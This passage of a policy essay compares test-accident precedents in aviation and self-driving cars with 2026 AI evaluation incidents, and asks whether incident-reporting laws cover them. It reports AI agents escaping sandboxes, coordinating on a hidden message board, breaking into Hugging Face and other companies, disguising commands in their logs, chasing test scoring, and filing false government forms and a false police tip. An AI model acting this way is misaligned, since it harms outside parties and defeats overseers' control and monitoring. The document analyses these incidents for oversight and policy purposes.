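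Both inquiries had the benefit of hindsight. After the G650's wing stalled at 11 degrees, it was easy to see which numbers mattered, but published findings had conflicted on how the ground affects a wing's maximum lift. Some of the NTSB's criticisms don't depend on hindsight, though. Under US Navy and Air Force test manuals, teams were already supposed to pause after an unexpected result until someone had explained it.

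Gulfstream suspended its take-off and landing performance tests until December 2011. It appointed a safety officer who reports to the company's president, rewrote the manual, and changed the stall warning to account for height above the ground. It kept the 6,000-foot guarantee, partly by raising the engines' maximum take-off thrust by 5%. The FAA approved the G650 in September 2012. The NTSB's ten recommendations included an independent safety audit before Gulfstream's next major test programme and new safety guidance for all companies that run flight tests.

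### Why the crashes were not private matters

All the dead and injured were professionals who had chosen dangerous work. The crashes still concern more than the companies and the families, because the crews' consent had limits, as it did in the drug trials. Test pilots accept that a prototype may behave unexpectedly, but the G650 crew had not agreed to fly with a stall warning that would sound too late, because nobody knew that it would.

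Both aircraft were meant to carry passengers. Gulfstream planned to seat up to 19 in the G650. Hart pointed out that hundreds of people were waiting to take commercial spaceflights, and that their only qualification was being able to pay for a ticket. Customers might have been the next victims if the companies had misunderstood what caused the crashes.

The tests put bystanders at some risk. The burning G650 stopped about 300 feet from the control tower at Roswell's airport, which had daily airline flights. Three controllers were on duty in the tower. Gulfstream had told the airport it would be testing there, but not that some of the tests were high-risk or when those would take place. The NTSB recommended that airports and test teams plan together for high-risk flights so that fire crews can be ready.

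Other manufacturers needed the results too. After speaking to several of them, the NTSB found that the industry might not fully understand how being close to the ground can reduce a wing's maximum lift, and it asked the FAA to warn aircraft makers in the United States and abroad. A company that investigated its own crash in private could have fixed its own jet without warning competitors, whose test crews might then have run into the same problem.

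These reasons apply to some tests that the aviation rules don't cover. In 2007, a tank for SpaceShipTwo's new rocket motor exploded during a ground test, killing three engineers and injuring three other people. The explosion killed more people than the 2014 crash, but an explosion on a test stand is not an aircraft accident under the NTSB's rules.

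## What harm have AI systems done outside the laboratory while under test?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the people who died in the SpaceShipTwo and G650 crashes, who were members of the test crews, she had no part in the test. The NTSB investigated all three crashes, which makes her case a useful link between the older precedents and AI.

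### A road test in Arizona

Uber had installed its own driving software in a Volvo SUV. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software made a mistake.

The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before the crash, while travelling at 43 miles (69 kilometres) per hour. It was then roughly 115 metres away, probably far enough to brake and avoid killing her, according to KQED. But the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, not as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she would go next, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains.

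Uber had not designed the software in its self-driving SUV to allow for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 23 metres away and could not stop in time.

The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It made the software wait a second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not cause erratic braking. Uber relied on Vasquez to deal with emergencies but did not design the software to alert her to them, as Connecticut Public (2018) reported from the NTSB's early findings. Investigators found no faults in the system, so a rule that required reports only of malfunctions could have missed the crash.

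Vasquez told investigators that she had been watching the software's display and had not used either of her phones until she called emergency services. Tempe police concluded that she had been watching an episode of the television talent show *The Voice*. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone.

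The board listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its inadequate supervision of safety drivers, and its failure to do enough about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board also cited Arizona's weak oversight of the tests and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

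The board listed the safety driver first among the causes of the Uber crash, whereas it had listed the company first in the SpaceShipTwo case. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

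Police investigate fatal road crashes whatever the driver is doing, so treating Herzberg's death as an incident required no special rule about tests. The case is good evidence that a test does not excuse harm to a bystander, but it is a weaker guide to tests that affect only computers and data.

### The hacking test that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026 used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To find out the most its models could do, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also let some agents work on a task for much longer than its public products allow.

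Two models took part in the break-in. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with its normal safeguards.

Uber had done something similar when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. Both companies removed a protection that ordinary customers would have had, and Uber relied on a driver to prevent harm while OpenAI relied on a sandbox. OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing protections and found that the instructions and software it uses to run ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym.

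The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent cannot finish its task without the internet. It tries to get around the restrictions and fails. |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note asking for a missing file. Other agents add notes of their own, which creates an improvised message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices some of this activity. |
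| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run take control of a software service that OpenAI's research systems share. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the run. They advise that it does not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use makes the service fail. Staff discover that someone has taken it over, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations on a rebuilt service. |
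| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 9 July | Agents break into an application that belongs to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data. |
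| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are breaking into its own research computers. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, tells the company and stops the evaluation. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

### Two chances to stop

On 27 June, staff responded to an alert about agents probing OpenAI's internal network and found that the agents were also leaving each other messages. They traced both to an evaluation of hacking ability, in which some hostile-looking activity was normal. This may be why they let it continue, though OpenAI doesn't give their reasons.

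The second missed chance is harder to excuse, because by 5 July responders had evidence that someone had gained administrator powers over the shared service. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's supplier the next day. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents reached the outside internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

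OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then realise that the message board existed or how significant the agents' messages were. They had repaired the service without working out why agents that were supposed to be isolated were cooperating. Under the military manuals the NTSB cited in the G650 case, a test team would have waited for an explanation before continuing. With hindsight, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

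OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which checks the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after it knew what to look for. The June alert shows that someone also has to decide to stop the test.

The May events happened while OpenAI was training the models, not evaluating them. OpenAI found no evidence linking the activity of 26 May to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed. The two are indirectly connected, however, because the research model had trained while agents were using the first message board, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around restrictions. A reporting rule limited to formal evaluations would have missed those early signs.

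### The systems and people affected

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers. They gained administrator access to at least one group of its computers, took passwords and keys for several other internal systems, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also changed one private collection and proposed another change to it, but nothing they wrote reached a released product.

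OpenAI's account of the damage is much longer and more serious than Hugging Face's first notice. Early reports of harm are often incomplete, which is one reason the FDA requires drug sponsors to send follow-up information.

Some of those harmed were Hugging Face users. Agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and another agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also used an application belonging to a Modal customer as a base for their attack, although Modal says its own platform remained secure. At another company, which OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1, agents stored stolen data and attack tools in a user's account. OpenAI found no sign of further harm to that company.

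Hugging Face bore the cost of finding the intruder and cleaning up. For four days after its announcement, the company did not know that the attack had come from a test. OpenAI and Hugging Face issued a joint statement on 21 July, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

OpenAI was also harmed when agents reached a store of its internal passwords and keys on 19 July, and it later had to rebuild part of its research system. OpenAI had chosen to run the test, so this damage is closer to the loss of a SpaceX booster than to the harm at Hugging Face. The intrusion was still useful to outsiders, because investigating it led OpenAI to the evidence about Hugging Face.

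### The independent account of the agents' behaviour

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the July message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board.

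Many of the agents were working on impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. ExploitGym's makers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but could not always tell in advance whether a software flaw could be exploited. In effect, OpenAI gave very persistent agents a lot of time to work on some problems that had no honest solution.

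OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that served as answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes, without breaking into Hugging Face.

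The motive matters for preventing a repeat, but it does not affect whether the event was an incident. Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, and some agents joined it after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

The researchers also found that the agents had studied how to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked, an agent had successfully disguised a command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scoring programs and monitors finally receive. The two statements may refer to different records. Even so, investigators of an AI test have to consider that the system they are studying may have edited some of the evidence, which was not a concern for those who examined the G650's flight data.

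### Break-ins that Anthropic found in old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to look for similar events in its own tests. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the records of 141,006 test runs showed Claude had broken into the working systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April.

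Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests, had provided the test environment. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the agents did not need to break out of a sandbox.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, the model wrote at some point in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

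In a second test, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful software package on a public site that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malicious code. Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

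An unreleased model carried out the third break-in. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases more a failure in how it ran the tests than in the models' values. This is a fair argument, since it had told the models that everything they could reach was part of an exercise. But the companies whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's explanation may affect who should fix the problem, and perhaps who should pay, but the break-ins should still be counted as incidents.

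Anthropic identified all three cases on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them at first, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic later found a fourth case in an evaluation built by the same partner. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

This sequence is strong evidence that developers should tell each other about test incidents. Anthropic was checking its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement, and within a week it had told two companies about break-ins they had missed. Without the announcement, those companies might not have found out until much later.

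### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed some less dramatic cases, most of which involved Claude using government websites without authorisation. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that one of the company's less advanced models was supposed to fill in a practice version of a visa form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the real US State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete applications.

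One application dated from May and the other 19 from August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. A department official told them that the department had not processed any of the applications and that no one had compromised its systems.

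The false tip came from another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can give Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. It filled in the form as if it might have information about a real case. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

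Philadelphia's police pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Officials also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The gap between the tip and the notice was actually 81 days. If Anthropic found the tip in late September with the other cases, most of that time had passed before the company knew about it.

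The harm in these two cases was slight. They also fit the thesis poorly, because Claude filled in public forms and did not break into anything. The murder tip is best described as a near miss, because if the spam filter had not caught it, it could easily have wasted detectives' time or led them to an innocent person. The visa forms were a smaller nuisance, though a larger batch of more complete applications might have delayed real applicants. Counting such events as incidents requires either adding a category, such as false submissions to a public body, or accepting that near misses count.

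In another case from the same disclosure, which fits the thesis better, an agent exploited a flaw in a state government's website to get public records without paying the usual fee. Cross also describes OpenAI's September disclosure that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several federal agencies' websites. One agent had reportedly used login details it found online to reach Census Bureau data.

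Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in in much the same way. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for agents in its internal tests while it reviews its security. A White House task force responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately, but Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this.

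### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

It is not clear whether the agent was under test at the time. If it was, the breach resembles the other computer intrusions, with a public health body as the victim. If OpenAI or a customer was using the agent for ordinary work, the breach is still an incident but has no bearing on how to treat harm done in tests. The argument should not rely on this case until someone establishes which it was. The case does show that a government can go months without learning about an AI agent in one of its systems.

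### Where the delays arose

Harm can go unreported because the tester has not found it, or because the tester has found it but not yet told anyone. In the 2026 cases with known dates, finding the harm usually took much longer than reporting it.

OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents nine days after the break-in began, and told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its three break-ins, then three days to notify the organisations. Anthropic also took at least 16 weeks to find the visa application from May and about ten weeks to find the murder tip. It told the State Department and the police perhaps one or two weeks after that.

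A deadline that starts only when the developer learns of the harm, like the FDA's 7-day rule, would therefore have barely shortened most of these waits. Regular checks of test records would have helped more. Anthropic found its first three break-ins within two days of starting to search records it already had.

Herzberg's case had no such delay because Vasquez called the emergency services at the scene. An intruder in a computer system may be harder to notice than a person lying in the road.

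| Case | Who was affected | Had they agreed to take part? | Harm | Who noticed first | Delay before they were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, March 2018 | Elaine Herzberg | No | Death | The safety driver | None; emergency call from the scene |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face, some of its users and users of two other services | No | Break-in, stolen credentials, copied private data and code | Hugging Face | 9 days for Hugging Face to learn the source |
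| Anthropic's first three break-ins, from April 2026 | Three organisations | No | Break-ins; stolen credentials in at least two cases | Anthropic | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Visa forms, May and August 2026 | US State Department | No | 20 false applications, none processed | Anthropic | More than 4 months for the first; about 5 to 10 weeks for the rest |
| Murder tip, July 2026 | Philadelphia police | No | One false tip, caught as spam | Anthropic | 81 days |
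| Medicare breach, June 2026 (unclear whether a test) | Australian government | No | Unauthorised access; direct effects described as minor | Unclear | About 2 to 4 months |

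## Do AI laws and incident definitions cover harm done in a test?

On 10 August 2026 a California official told state lawmakers that the break-in at Hugging Face had not met the threshold for a mandatory report. A reporting law can fail to cover an event like this because it leaves out tests, or because it counts only more serious harm. Extending a law to tests won't help if the event was excluded because nobody got hurt.

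These gaps are easier to tell apart in two of the 2026 cases, the Hugging Face break-in and the 20 incomplete visa applications that a Claude model sent to the US State Department.

### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Sidhu and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena, but neither takes effect until January 2027.

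An event is a critical safety incident if:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that a trained model consists of), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

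A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Serious injuries to more than 50 people also count.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could not qualify under the categories for stolen weights or loss of control. No known damage from it comes near $1 billion. The visa applications fail to qualify for the same reasons. None of these three categories mentions tests, so an injury during an evaluation could qualify as easily as one caused by a product on sale.

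The thresholds can produce odd results. If an agent escapes from a test, takes over a warehouse robot and breaks a worker's arm, the developer probably has to report it, because a broken arm is a bodily injury. But if an agent escapes and destroys the records of thousands of small firms, causing a $900 million loss but no injuries, the developer has to report it only if the deception category applies, because the loss is below $1 billion.

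"Loss of control" is also hard to define. In CalMatters' transcript of the August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), John Lindsay of OpenAI said that what counts depends on several factors, such as whether the model was working towards the objective it had been given and whether people could contain it. By that standard, OpenAI could argue that it had not fully lost control of its agents because they were still trying to pass the test, though Hugging Face might disagree.

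### The words about evaluations

Only SB 53's deception category mentions evaluations, and people disagree about what it excludes. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also described the law's reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

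Both descriptions are too broad. The exclusion does not apply to the other three categories, and within the deception category it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so they think the break-in arguably falls outside the exclusion.

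Their narrower reading fits the wording better. If California's lawmakers had wanted to exempt everything that happens in an evaluation, they could have left out the words about what the evaluation was designed to do. The narrower exemption is also sensible, because developers design some tests to get a model to deceive them, and without the exemption they might have to report that deception.

This exemption resembles the FAA's exception for test-induced damage, which excuses a result that the company described beforehand. But the FAA's exception ends if the test damages an outsider's property, and California's has no such limit. If a developer tested whether an agent would lie to its monitors, and the agent lied and then broke into a hospital's billing system, the deception category would probably not apply. The exemption would then excuse harm to an outsider because it happened in a test,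 which counts against the thesis. It is weaker evidence than an aviation or drug rule, because SB 53 is less than a year old and is not based on a long record of accidents.

The break-in also has to meet the category's other conditions, including deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had disguised their commands, which makes deception easier to establish.

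Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less harm than an event that kills dozens of people. They add that most improvements in AI ability raise the risk of catastrophe to some degree, so a loose reading could make almost any advance reportable.

One could argue that SB 53 does cover what OpenAI's agents did in July. The law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading a developer's control, among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the agents did both. To decide whether to report such an event, a developer would still have to judge how much it had changed the risk, and two honest companies could reach different answers.

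Drug sponsors must report some injuries when they only suspect that the drug was the cause. SB 53's deception category has no similar provision for suspected cases. Deception and increased risk may both be impossible to establish before an investigation, so they are poor conditions for requiring a first report.

The visa applications more clearly fail SB 53's deception requirement, because the deception must be aimed at the developer and the incomplete forms went to the State Department. Accounts of the case do not suggest that the model hid anything from Anthropic. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and this was one of Anthropic's less advanced models, so the law may not have covered it.

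### What California's officials decided

The official at the August hearing was Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division of the Office of Emergency Services. He told the committee that the state had learned of the recent incidents through voluntary disclosure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, later asked whether the state had received any reports through its new SB 53 portal. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

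Snow did not explain which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then mentioned the thresholds for computing power and spending, along with injury or death to 50 people and $1 billion in damage. Neither gave the evaluation wording as the reason in this exchange. The hearing is therefore evidence that the state did not consider the break-in reportable, but it does not support KQED's explanation.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is a fair aim, given how many useless reports the FDA receives. Arnold and Llerena answer that existing AI laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so they could cover many more events without adding much burden. More demanding reports could still be required only in the worst cases.

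If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the incident, 15 days after it found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and later published far more than a brief summary. A report to the state would also have stayed out of public view unless someone chose to release it, because the bill exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

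A reporting duty would make more difference with a developer that preferred to keep quiet. Large developers that break SB 53 face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but staying silent about an event outside the four categories breaks no reporting rule. KQED said that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often this has happened. It also said that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. A company hacked during an AI test may therefore have to disclose the breach even when the developer that caused it does not.

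SB 53 gives the state one other source of information about unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which Snow described as quarterly summaries. This requirement is partly equivalent to the drug rule on dangerous laboratory findings, but a summary need not mention a particular break-in.

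### Attempts to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposed definition would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

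That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss. It would exclude the visa applications, because the model used a public form and took nothing confidential. The proposal's new category of harm is more important than its addition of the words "training or evaluation", because SB 53 can already apply to an unreleased model that injures someone. Adding those words without also lowering the harm threshold would have made little difference in July.

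The request came in the last days of the legislative session. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on independent verification of AI systems and on AI auditors, neither of which changed the incident definition. Later that month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) referred to agents that had worked together to defeat their developers' security measures.

The order also led to expert recommendations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, lists wider incident reporting among them, along with state power to order an emergency shutdown. These were still proposals, so the four categories apparently remain unchanged. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53 published a week earlier, also listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among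 the things California still needed to secure.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in because it offered several ways to trigger a report. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so nobody can test this claim in practice. Wiener also has an interest in saying so, since SB 1047 was his bill.

### The European Union's exclusion for tests

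The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers 2 days to report a serious incident that disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident, like California's first three categories, requires that harm has already happened.

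Of the four outcomes, the fundamental rights one is the most likely to cover the Hugging Face case. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the agents copied some Hugging Face users' private data. Whether the copying qualifies would depend on whether the data identified real people and whose legal obligations it breached. The visa applications do not fit any of the four outcomes.

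Unlike SB 53, the AI Act also has a general exclusion for tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation.

The rules for these real-world trials are the part of AI law most like the drug rules. Under Article 60, a company may test certain high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, before putting them on the market. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it to the national authority. It must also fix the problem immediately, suspend the trial until it has done so, or end the trial. This is good evidence for the thesis, because the EU excused developers from the Act while their tests stayed in the laboratory but restored the duty to report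 for tests outside it.

OpenAI's evaluation is hard to classify as either a laboratory test or a real-world test, because OpenAI planned a laboratory test and its agents extended it into the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial that a company sets up to gather data and check that a system meets the legal requirements, which seems a poor description of an escape. A developer could therefore argue that everything its agents did remained part of an excluded test.

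A regulator might reply that breaking into another company's servers is not a testing activity. It could also point out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already on sale, so OpenAI was not testing it before release. The second reply would not apply to the unreleased model, which carried out most of the break-in. If the developer's argument succeeded, the EU law would be the clearest example of a law that excuses harm to outsiders because it happened in a test.

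Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving such a model. If the five days began on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report.

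This duty started in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. The break-in happened three weeks before that date, so OpenAI may have had this duty before the Commission could punish a breach of it.

Article 73 was also originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the first major amendment to the Act came into force around then. The Commission had proposed changes in November 2025 mainly to postpone the high-risk rules, so most of those duties have probably not started. The duty on makers of general-purpose models is more relevant to OpenAI.

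OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The brief does not give the contents of the notice or say whether OpenAI sent it voluntarily or because the law required it. The notice therefore does not prove that the Act covers escapes from a test.

### Two definitions without legal force

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is wider than the EU's. It includes events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, so it covers models that a company has not released. Property damage does not have to be serious to count, and breaches of intellectual property law also count.

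The Hugging Face break-in should qualify as an incident, because agents copied four private collections of source code. The visa applications are harder to classify, because the listed harms don't include a small nuisance to a government office. They might be an "AI hazard", the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The AI Incident Database accepts cases of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Its editors listed the Hugging Face case as *Incident 1604* (2026), even though the page describes the event as happening during a cybersecurity evaluation. They named both Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed parties. Under the thesis, only Hugging Face would count, since OpenAI chose to run the test.

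The editors also filed a report about the Modal customer under the same number. That is reasonable if one escape counts as one incident, but it means the number of incidents can be lower than the number of victims. Sidhu and colleagues list how to decide when a single incident begins and ends as one of the field's unsolved problems.

For the visa applications, an editor would have to decide whether a batch of incomplete forms nearly harmed anyone. One could argue that it did, but that would be a loose use of "nearly".

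Neither definition requires anyone to report an incident. The database depends largely on news stories and company statements, so it could not have listed the Hugging Face case before someone disclosed it.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a different approach. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" for these systems, which is the government's preferred term for advanced AI.

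Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep people in charge. The actions may occur during development, evaluation or use, and they "may or may not affect an external party". The definition therefore includes tests and does not require harm, which avoids both gaps in the other rules.

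A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. On 8 May an agent at OpenAI tried to get around the limits on internet access and failed, which looks like a near miss. On 26 May agents there reached the internet without permission, which looks like a control incident, even though the break-in at Hugging Face came more than six weeks later.

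The July break-in easily fits the definition. The visa applications probably fit too, because the agencies list unauthorised communications or interactions with outsiders among their examples. Hoefer (2026) agrees in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, noting that nobody had hacked the model and that this was not a conventional intrusion. The remaining doubt is whether 20 incomplete forms were "significant". In their guidance, the agencies ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leave common scores for future work.

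The definition could miss some harm that the thesis would count. An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Suppose an engineer means to give an agent the address of a practice server but mistypes it, and the agent breaks into a dentist's appointment system. The agent followed its instructions, so this may not be a control incident. It would still be a cybersecurity incident under the older federal definition that the guidance quotes, which depends on what happened to the information or computer system. A reporting rule would need both definitions to be sure of covering harm like the dentist's.

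In another respect, the federal definition is much wider than the thesis. An agent that defeats its operator's monitoring without leaving the sandbox could cause a control incident under the federal definition, but the event would be a finding under the thesis. The difference comes partly from their purposes. The agencies want companies to learn from failures of control, and companies can learn as much from a failure inside a sandbox as from one outside it. The thesis is about when harm creates a duty to people beyond the company.

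Three of the ten practices concern reporting. They ask companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer says the guidance includes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before agents resume work. Companies should give outsiders a way to report problems, which might have helped Hugging Face if it had known whose agents were attacking it.

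*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes this guidance as voluntary and as the federal government's most detailed on securing sandboxes during AI tests.

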